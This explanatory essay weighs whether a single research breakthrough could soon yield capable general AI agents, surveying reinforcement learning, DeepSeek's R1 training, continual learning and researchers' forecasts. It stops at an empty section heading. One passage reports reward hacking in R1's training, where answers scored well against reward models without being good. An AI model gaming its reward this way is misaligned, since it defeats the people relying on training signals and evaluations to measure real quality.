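# Whether a single research breakthrough could soon produce capable general AI agents

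## The claim and the terms it depends on

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large quantities of text to predict what comes next. They answer questions, write code and summarise documents. Since about 2023 developers have used them to run agents, programs that work towards a goal over many steps instead of giving a single reply. Some researchers believe that today's agents lack one essential thing, and that discovering it would soon lead to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can plan and act across most kinds of work. Others think that nothing essential is missing, that several things are, or that language models are the wrong foundation.

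Much of this argument uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine with the range of a human mind. People use the term so loosely that the narrower question of whether one discovery would soon produce capable agents needs its own terms.

### The vocabulary

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting, observing the result and choosing the next action. *The Near Future of AI is Action-Driven*, apparently written by jmcdonnell in late 2022, gives an invented example in which a customer wants to cancel a meal-kit order. The model looks up the policy, which allows cancellation until three days before shipping. It finds the customer's shipping date, runs a line of code to count the days left and gets two. It then passes the case to a human colleague and writes to the customer to explain. None of these steps is difficult, but each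 depends on the result of the one before.

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the meal-kit case, these are the policy search, the customer database, the code interpreter and the program that feeds each result back to the model. The model by itself only produces text, so an agent can fail because of a poor harness as well as a poor model.

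A capable general agent is one that can do most work a skilled person does at a computer, including unfamiliar work, with little supervision. Modern coding agents meet part of this definition. Gupta's *From Prediction to Action* describes them as taking a high-level specification, searching the existing code, running tests and returning a working solution. To meet the full definition, the same system would also have to take over an insurer's backlog of claims at short notice, with no experience of such work, and know when to ask for help. The definition excludes physical work, such as cleaning a house.

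Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences before taking them. Search is a procedure that generates several possible continuations, evaluates them and keeps the best. In *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project*, the newsletter Understanding AI asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to seat fifteen wedding guests at five tables of three, given a list of who refused to sit with whom. GPT-4 filled three tables in order. It then had only two tables left for a group that included Henry, Louise and Margaret, no two of whom would share a table. A planner would have noticed at the start that those three needed separate tables, while a search procedure would have reached the dead end, gone back and tried another arrangement.

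Before GPT-4 got stuck, it had seated Grant with Ingrid, whom he had asked to avoid, though the newsletter said it had made no identifiable mistake by then. The example therefore contains a simple error as well as a failure to look ahead, and people can easily confuse the two when they judge whether a model can plan.

Scaling means improving a system by giving known methods more computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), such as by training the same network design with ten times the computation. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. In 2013 the laboratory DeepMind used RL to train a network to play Atari video games. The network played by trial and error, estimated the score likely to follow each joystick move, and improved its estimates as it went. A reasoning model is a language model that RL has trained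 to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers or acts. The standard early example is OpenAI's o1, from 2024. OpenAI says RL was the main technique behind o1, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) repeats this account.

The whole claim depends on the word "breakthrough", which here means a new method that removes a limit that scaling up existing methods had left in place. Reasoning models are probably the best recent candidate, but even they are arguable, since reinforcement learning and language models already existed and the novelty was in making them work together. The line between scaling and innovation is also blurry, so some disagreements about whether AI needs a breakthrough are about what counts as scaling. Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that scaling up "also involves innovation, by the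 way".

### Four premises

The claim combines four premises:

- (a) Today's systems lack something essential, which further scaling will not supply.
- (b) It is one thing.
- (c) Researchers can find it soon, which means within about five years.
- (d) Once they have it, it quickly yields capable general agents, with no second long stretch of research in between.

All four have to hold. Someone who gives each of them a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 24% chance. A low figure is no reason to think capable agents are far off, because the people who reject (a) often expect them soonest, since they think existing methods are enough.

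Others accept (a) but reject (b). *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, lists six gaps: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without losing earlier skills), learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. On this view, closing each gap requires fundamental research of unpredictable length, so (c) is unsupported too.

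Hassabis comes closer to the claim than most. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI, though he allowed that scaling might be enough. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can take into account at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. That is more than two, but a single method might deal with several of them. For example, a system that kept learning from experience would have less need of a separate memory.

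He has also grown more confident about (c). Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* that in February he expected AGI in five to eight years. By October he was telling the Wall Street Journal two to three years, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*. Both estimates are for AGI in his demanding sense, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of a human mind, which his company is trying to build.

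Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a different kind of system, built around a world model, which is an internal or separate model that predicts what follows from an action. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, his company, AMI Labs, aims to build machines that also have persistent memory and can reason and plan. LeCun accepts (a) in its strongest form but rejects (b) as most people mean it, because he proposes a new foundation rather than a missing part that someone could add to a language model.

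People who expect gradual progress object to (d) because they think each discovery brings only a modest gain. *An alternative way to forecast AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead describes a field that advances by breaking through barriers, with benchmark scores rising sharply soon after each breakthrough. This account supports (d) but weakens (c), because it implies that the size of one jump is little help in predicting when the next will come.

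### Where the claim came from

The modern form of the claim dates from 2022 and 2023 and was based on models that developers have since replaced. jmcdonnell wrote of systems like the meal-kit agent, "This is not 10 year tech", but conceded that the latest version of GPT-3 would probably not have handled the case consistently. In March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, and the model broke it into tasks, attempted one by searching the web or working with a file, read the result and chose the next step.

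AutoGPT attracted enormous attention and mostly failed. It repeated steps it had already taken, drifted from the goal, or looped until users stopped paying for it. Putting GPT-4 in a loop had made it an agent, but not a good one. The obvious likely cause was the weakness that the wedding problem exposed. GPT-4 wrote its answer from left to right and had no dependable way to look ahead or go back.

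In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters, in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Hetzner (2023) wrote in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that the project was called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") and had reportedly solved grade-school mathematics. Some staff felt that it might be a breakthrough in the company's pursuit of AGI, according to Fortune (2023).

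This was weak evidence. Reuters had not seen the letter, as Understanding AI pointed out, and later reporting had not tied the dismissal to Q*. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the chief technology officer had told employees what the press stories were about, without commenting on their accuracy.

Researchers speculated about what Q\* was, noting that Q-learning is a form of RL and A\* is a classic search algorithm. Lambert (2023), in *The Q\* hypothesis*, guessed that it combined tree-of-thoughts search, in which a language model explores branching lines of reasoning, with a process reward model, which scores each step. Understanding AI guessed something similar. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had already said in October that models would need to start searching to solve problems creatively. One social-media post, preserved in the forum thread *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough*,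 said that OpenAI had probably solved planning for small models and called the result "a fundamental breakthrough that is the crux of agentic behavior". The post asserted premises (a), (b) and (d) on the basis of a school mathematics result that nobody outside the company had been able to examine.

Understanding AI was sceptical at the time, for a reason that still holds. A person working at a whiteboard learns something from every failed attempt and so gets better at choosing the next one, whereas a trained network stays fixed however long it searches.

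### Where the dispute lies now

Language models now on sale can carry a task through many steps, which critics in 2023 complained they could not do. By December 2025, the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, and developers have released stronger models since. People who still think something is missing now cite other shortcomings.

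One complaint is about reliability, as Hassabis observed in February 2026 that the systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary questions wrong if the wording is awkward. Another is about judgment, since he considers finding the right question much harder than answering it. Similarly, Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to adopt the term AGI, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI's newest flagship model, Astra, only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark.

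Developers still train a model, freeze it and then deploy it, as Understanding AI described, so it doesn't learn on the job. Physical action lags behind all other capabilities. The Transmitter wrote that nobody yet knows how to build an autonomous system that can clean a house or run a laboratory, though Hassabis expects significant breakthroughs in robotics within two to three years.

Planning is still on his list, but in a weaker form. He now says that models plan over short horizons but not long ones. Scaling might well fix a limitation of degree like this, so it supports premise (a) less strongly than a model's complete inability to learn once it is in use.

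### Why the definition changes the answer

OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived years ago. "We got AGI when we started to have language", he told Musser, reasoning that a model which has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, denies that today's machines qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. The two men could agree on everything Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks nothing essential to generality is missing, while Bach thinks an inefficient learner lacks something essential, however much useful work it does.

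*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent survey of these disagreements. Published by RAND, an American research organisation, it sets out eight definitions of AGI. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work, another to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and a third to automate nearly all AI research. A fourth compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. By that measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the critical deficits. A discovery in continual learning could raise that last score sharply. It is much less clear whether a system needs such a discovery to do most economically valuable work, since an agent that keeps good notes may be as useful to an employer as one that remembers.

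Even within one survey, AI researchers' forecasts varied with the wording. Their median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". In their summary, Sarma and colleagues use "high-level machine intelligence" to mean machines that outperform humans at every task, but in a later chapter they use it to mean machines that do most professions as well as a typical person.

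Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers found invented citations and conflated concepts in the drafts, and say they stayed alert to blind spots that the models might share. The report is useful as a survey of published positions but deserves less weight as a judgment of which are right, particularly on what language models can become.

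Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They split it into whether more computation and data will keep producing gains and whether those gains would ever amount to general intelligence. They treat how fast the economy would change as a separate question. Someone who expects firms to adopt agents slowly can still accept all four premises, because (d) is about whether such agents exist, not how many firms use them.

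The single-breakthrough claim fits none of the positions in Sarma and colleagues' summary. Those who think current architectures suffice expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, those who think it needs targeted innovations expect it in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and those who think it needs a new paradigm expect it in the 2050s or later. In this summary, people who think new ideas are needed expect AGI later, whereas the claim combines the need for a new idea with an early date. Sarma and colleagues allow for hybrid views, and Hassabis clearly holds one.

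They also describe a harsher possibility, that current systems cannot even invent the architecture that would succeed them. Premise (c) would then depend on human researchers alone. For evidence, they would look at how models behave when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising at that scale, so the informative result would be performance on really new tasks.

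## The view that existing methods are enough

Some of the people who build the leading models think premise (a) is false. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the boldest statement of this view at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. When people look back and ask when AGI was created, he told reporters, "I think it's going to be about this time", and perhaps with this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), so the date commits him to less than it seems. His account of how AGI arrived is more useful. He once expected it to arrive in one big moment but now says it came in bits and pieces (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

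In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that whether memory sits in a network's parameters, and whether the network is a transformer (the design behind today's language models), "are details", and that the system mainly needs to adapt to its user's needs. Current agents keep written notes in a scratchpad. He said this simple method "goes unreasonably far", although two years earlier people would have insisted on very long context windows. On this view, a system can do the job without the mechanism that humans use.

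Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made a similar argument about the supply of training text. He conceded that developers were close to running out but said, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker", because there were many ways around the shortage. The remark appears in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner.

Brockman was launching a product, and outside testers were less enthusiastic. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the benchmarks OpenAI cited, declined to call Astra AGI. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found no gain over OpenAI's previous model on its general index, according to Live Science, though OpenAI's own tests showed gains of 10% to 20% in specialised fields. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run "by far", which used more than 100,000 processors for pretraining, so the lack of improvement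 on the general index is hard to reconcile with the view that scale alone drives progress.

### How developers build an agent

The best evidence for this view is how much developers have achieved with a few steps. They pretrain a network on text, train it by RL on tasks whose outcome a program can check, and put it in a harness with tools. OpenAI has not disclosed the details for Astra. The fullest public account of such training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its reasoning model R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1 is well behind current models, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still treats its training as the standard reference for the method.

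DeepSeek first pretrained a network of 671 billion parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. This produced a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some of its reasoning from them.

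DeepSeek then applied RL directly to the base model. Developers usually train a model on worked examples first, but the researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. They did not reward the reasoning itself, which is why people call this outcome-only RL.

DeepSeek named the resulting model R1-Zero. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the human average. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. DeepSeek had not taught it these habits, although the pretraining text contained many examples of worked reasoning that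 it could imitate.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore first trained R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran RL, trained it on a wider set of examples that included ordinary writing, and ran RL again. In the second round of RL, DeepSeek added reward models, which are networks trained to grade answers that no simple rule can check.

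R1 was still not an agent. It could not use a search engine or even a calculator, though Guo and colleagues expected to fix this in the next version because an RL environment for tool use isn't hard to build. Developers can train the model on the whole sequence of commands and results in the same way, with the reward still coming at the end.

Computer use lets agents operate more software. Brockman told Stratechery that for the past two years, someone had to write a connector for each program an agent was to operate, and that much software had no interface to connect to. A model that reads the screen and uses the keyboard and mouse needs no connector. OpenAI had this idea in 2015 but had to wait for a model good enough to carry it out.

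### Outcome-only training on one coding task

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The trainer has a set of tests, including a list with repeated numbers and a list with only one entry. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write sixteen separate attempts. A program runs the tests on each. Say that four attempts pass everything and earn a reward of 1, while the other twelve earn 0. (The format reward is left out for simplicity.)

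GRPO then compares each attempt with its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the passing attempts slightly more likely and those in the failing attempts slightly less likely. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the method caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalises drift from a recent copy of the model. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each step.

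The reward doesn't identify which line of code was wrong. If a passing attempt contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too, and only averaging over many attempts removes it. Rare successes affect the update most, since a single pass among sixteen attempts would have an advantage of nearly +4. But if all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs tasks that the model can already do some of the time.

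### "Unhobbling" and the record of fallen walls

Aschenbrenner's essay is an early statement of the whole position. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, and added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", or removing handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. He compared models to a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Developers removed that handicap by letting models write out their steps.

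He cited tests by METR as evidence. GPT-4's base model completed 5% of the agent tasks, and the version OpenAI first released completed 20%. Further training and a better harness raised the figure to nearly 40% without changing the base model.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that models had no long-term memory, could not use a computer, mostly didn't think before answering, could not work independently on a project for days, and knew little about their user's business. He expected developers to fix enough of this by 2027 to turn the chatbot into something like a colleague. Since then, reasoning models have begun to think before answering, agents have gone from working for minutes to working for hours, and companies have started selling models that can use a computer. Memory has improved mainly by having models keep notes.

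This record supports an inductive argument that models will probably gain the abilities they still lack, since critics have repeatedly said models would never do things that they then did. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, but GPT-4 got one two months later.

### Which gaps closed by scale alone

The argument is weaker than it looks, because "existing methods" has quietly come to include methods that did not exist when the critics spoke.

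Scale alone explains some of the progress so far. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-3 was simply a larger version of GPT-2, and it could write coherent paragraphs and do basic arithmetic, while GPT-2 could write only a few plausible sentences.

Progress in competition mathematics gives this view mixed support. When researchers published the MATH benchmark in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of its problems, and they wrote that further progress would probably need new algorithms. The best models reached 50% within a year and over 90% by 2024. Aschenbrenner presents this as an obstacle that scaling overcame, but his own figures suggest that new methods also contributed. He says that prompting a model to write out its steps helped as much on such problems as using more than ten times the computation, and that later training raised GPT-4's score from about 50% to 72%. The researchers were partly right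 that progress would need new methods, but wrong to think these would be hard to find.

Reasoning models are the most important case. R1-Zero had the same design and pretraining as the base model that scored 15.6%, so RL accounts for the improvement. Whether RL was a breakthrough depends on whether scaling could have produced the same improvement without it. Guo and colleagues say only that achieving reasoning ability through pretraining typically takes a great deal of computation, which suggests that RL is a way to get there with less computation rather than the only way. If RL does count as a breakthrough, people who thought in 2023 that one essential thing was missing were correct, and OpenAI found it within about a year. Even so, another two years of work on tools, computer use and note-keeping followed before Brockman made his claim, which counts against premise (d).

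Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for trusting the trend lines, and that case itself includes an expected breakthrough. He warned that pretraining would exhaust the supply of text and that "without something new here, this paradigm will (at least naively) run out". He hoped for an equivalent of the stage at which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself, and he wrote of the laboratory that managed it that "their breakthrough will be the key to AGI".

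Tool use and long tasks look more like engineering. DeepSeek treated tool use as another training environment to build, and written notes are hardly a discovery. But OpenAI keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't rule out that Astra depends on a new one. Brockman said that progress looks exponential from a distance and like a series of paradigm shifts up close. Someone could accept both descriptions and still think the next shift has yet to happen.

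The record of closed gaps also has a selection problem. The gaps that closed most visibly had benchmarks, and benchmarks in mathematics and programming usually come with an answer key, which outcome-only RL also needs. The record is therefore a better guide to work that a program can mark than to other work.

### Work without an answer key

Most paid work has no automated tests to check it. For the insurer's backlog of claims, a program can check whether an agent calculated a payout correctly, but not easily whether its letter to a widow was tactful. If the agent advises contesting a claim, the insurer may wait two years for a court ruling that shows whether the advice was wise. If RL needs quick and reliable feedback, it may produce agents that are superb at mathematics and programming while leaving much office work unchanged.

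DeepSeek met both difficulties in training R1. For writing and similar tasks it used reward models, but longer training against them led to reward hacking, in which a model's answers score well without being good, so DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round. Software engineering had reliable tests, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little RL on such tasks, and R1 was not much better at them than the company's earlier model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes scaling RL to complex tasks without a reliable grader as an open challenge.

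Defenders of this view have two replies. The first is that trainers can grade work with rubrics. A second model checks a letter against specific criteria, such as whether it states the decision clearly and explains how to appeal, and the trainer turns the marks into a reward. The second is that skills may transfer between tasks. A model that has learned to check its work in mathematics may also check it when drafting a contract.

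R1's intermediate versions offer a rough test of both. The first round of RL, which concentrated on reasoning, raised the AIME score from 59% to 74%, but very little of this gain transferred to general requests. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of such requests, rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while the score on Arena-Hard, another test of how well answers please a judge, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final round, which used reward models, raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3.

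By these measures, graded rewards therefore produced a gain that transfer did not. But DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness grader on another model's judgments, collected with Arena-Hard's prompt format, so some of that gain may come from training for the benchmark. These reward models also gave a single overall score, so the result is only indirect evidence about rubrics.

Evidence from 2026 is suggestive at best. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on a set of expert mathematics problems and 100% on a test of exploiting security flaws, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that run across several applications. This is the pattern we would expect if the objection is right. However, Astra scored only 57.9% on a benchmark of terminal and software tasks, where results are comparatively easy to check, so some of the difference must come from how hard each benchmark is.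 Artificial Analysis found that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

On the other side, an executive at Harvey, a legal AI company, said in a testimonial in OpenAI's own announcement that Astra approaches legal work like a discerning lawyer. OpenAI also said that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If that role includes grading, OpenAI has relied heavily on the first reply, but it hasn't published enough to show whether that worked.

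### Whether RL adds abilities or brings them out

Researchers also dispute what RL does even where rewards are reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions of the same models after RL. The comparison used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

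A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 independent tries. RL might raise the 2% to 90%, which would make the model much more useful without letting it solve any new problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and that it often narrows the range of problems they can solve at all.

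To check whether lucky guesses explained the result, the researchers read the base models' reasoning on the hardest problems. Most of the problems the models solved had at least one sound derivation. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

Research mentioned in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward-based training, supports the same conclusion. It found that random and even incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any improvement must come from something the model could already do. This also makes the result of Yue and colleagues harder to interpret, because most of their mathematics experiments used the Qwen2.5 family, which may respond unusually to RL.

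Their models were also small and their training runs fairly short. One of the coding models had 7 billion parameters and 832 steps of RL, against R1-Zero's 671 billion and 10,400. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. This is plausible because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all sixteen attempts fail, but training on easier problems first may make an occasional success more likely and so give it something to learn from. Neither result establishes what happens in the much larger runs used to train current agents.

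Making an agent more reliable may be enough to make it capable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task without error about 37% of the time, assuming that mistakes are independent and that it can't recover from them. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning could produce that improvement without teaching the model anything new, and employers would then have a tool that usually completes long jobs instead of failing most of them.

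The dispute matters more for unfamiliar work. If RL only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, then the base model limits what RL can achieve. Raising that limit would require more or better text, and developers have already used much of what exists. Yue and colleagues found that a model can gain new patterns of reasoning by learning from a stronger one, but a laboratory that already has the strongest model can't use this approach. They also suggested scaling up RL and letting models interact with an environment over many turns. Developers of agents were already working on both, and neither requires an undiscovered method.

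## The view that one, two or many pieces are missing

Many researchers expect reinforcement learning and better harnesses to take language models further but doubt that these will be enough. They accept premise (a), that something essential is missing, and would add it to today's models rather than start again. They disagree about premise (b), that only one thing is missing, and some have given different numbers in different interviews.

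### Hassabis's even odds

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until recently and is now its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He is sure that large pretrained models will be part of AGI. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that the only debate in his mind is whether they are "a key component or the only component". When pressed, he leaned towards the view that something more is needed.

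In April, Hassabis said in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview before an audience of company founders, that known techniques might reach AGI with incremental improvements, or that one or two big ideas might still be missing. He put the chance that any are missing at "about 50-50" and doubted that more than two are. So even Hassabis gives premise (a) only an even chance. The chance that exactly one idea is missing must be lower, because his 50% includes the case where two are missing.

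In another interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, Hassabis said that DeepMind puts half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that AGI will probably need both. This figure is similar to the previous one, but it describes how DeepMind divides its work, and most innovation falls well short of a breakthrough.

Hassabis's list of missing pieces has changed since he spoke to Kantrowitz. In New Delhi in February he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, according to Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*. In April he named continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency. Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, wrote that an earlier list included world models and that Hassabis sometimes seems to say "long-term memory" when he means continual learning.

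Every version of the list of missing pieces includes continual learning. Developers now mostly work around its absence by putting whatever the model needs to know into the context window, which Hassabis compared to using duct tape. A million-token window is far larger than human working memory, which holds about seven items, but naively recording live video would fill it in about twenty minutes. Even with unlimited room, finding the right item for a decision would take computation. Hassabis would like experience to change the model itself, and he told Kantrowitz that nobody had worked out how to do this. DeepMind's game-playing programs learned this way, but only within games, and he doesn't know whether their methods will work in the real world.

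He also wants AI to be able to invent a game like Go when given a description of a game that takes five minutes to learn and several lifetimes to master. He told the founders that today's systems clearly can't do this and that something is still missing, but he allowed that nothing might be missing and that a brilliant enough person might get such a result with current tools. Failures are therefore weak evidence that something is missing, because the fault may lie in how people use the system.

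His predicted dates for AGI have changed more than his list of missing pieces. In January 2025 he expected AGI in three to five years, and a year later in five to ten. In a conversation at Stanford in the spring of 2026, which McDowell (2026) published, he said about 2030, give or take a year. By October he said two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes the latest change partly to progress with agents. Nobody had publicly demonstrated one of his missing ideas in the meantime, so he seems to have grown more confident because existing methods were working better than he had expected. This is a reason to doubt premise (a).

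### The case for one missing ability

The strongest case that a single weakness lies behind the others comes from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to the summary of his view in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), one of the most basic problems with current models is that they generalise far worse than people. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said more data and computation would still bring gains, but not another leap like those of the previous decade, so the field was returning to research.

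Sutskever illustrated this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then create more.

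Poor generalisation would explain why models score well on tests but disappoint in use. Developers choose RL tasks partly with benchmarks in mind. This choice would hardly matter if practice on one kind of problem helped with the rest, but a model that generalises badly becomes excellent at tasks that resemble the benchmarks and improves much less at others. DeepSeek's R1 showed something like this pattern after its first round of RL.

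Sutskever would not tell Patel what the solution was, but he said the result would resemble a gifted and eager fifteen-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it. On this account, the breakthrough produces a learner that becomes a capable agent only after spending time at work. That weakens premise (d) a little. The delay could be short, though, if thousands of copies learned different jobs and pooled what they had learned.

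His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had published no research by August 2026, when rumours spread that its first model was close. According to 机器之心, Martin Casado of a16z, a venture capital firm invested in SSI, wrote that he had been given access to the most important model release of the year, but he did not name the model. Andrew Curran, an AI news commentator, passed on what he called an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) was just as tentative. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described SSI by its goal and funding and mentioned no model.

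As with Q\* in 2023, these were second-hand reports about a result that outsiders could not examine, and this time one of the sources had invested in the company. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* argues that Nvidia would not have invested $5 billion in SSI in July without being reasonably certain that the work would produce results. But Nvidia also makes the processors SSI will run on, which gives it another reason to invest. The article also says SSI may not be building on language models as we know them, in which case Sutskever belongs only partly to this camp.

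Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, says that a model has no good way to update its knowledge after a failure. When models fail, he says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly". He would not call a system AGI unless it could work its way out of difficulties. He also calls model training fragile compared with human learning, which steadies itself.

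GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1, gives Tworek's complaint some support. A model trained this way learns nothing from the problems it always fails, which are often the ones that teach people most. Within a single task, though, an agent can read an error message and try something else, and today's agents do this for hours. His complaint is therefore stronger when applied to lasting learning than to recovery within a task. Tworek has first-hand knowledge of these methods, but he left OpenAI to work on this problem, so he now has a stake in its importance.

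Patel came to a similar view as a user. In his June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. They did each task passably but never got better at it. He argued that employees are useful mainly because they pick up context, notice their own mistakes and improve with practice. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once and leaves. The teacher can write more detailed notes for each new student, but the students still can't learn to play by reading them.

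Brockman's claim that written notes go "unreasonably far" is a direct reply to this, and agents have become much better at using notes since Patel wrote. The saxophone example may also favour Patel's side, because playing is a physical skill that is hard to put into words. An insurer can write down most of what a claims handler needs to know, though perhaps not how to sense which customers are lying.

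In December 2025 Patel added that if developers expected to have a human-like learner soon, they would hardly be paying to train models on one office program after another, since such a learner would pick up those skills on the job. He also expected progress on continual learning to be gradual. GPT-3 could already learn a task from examples in its prompt in 2020, and developers were still improving that ability years later. He thought a first version of continual learning might appear within a year, but that matching people could take another five to ten years. Patel therefore more or less accepts premise (b) and rejects (d).

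### The longer lists

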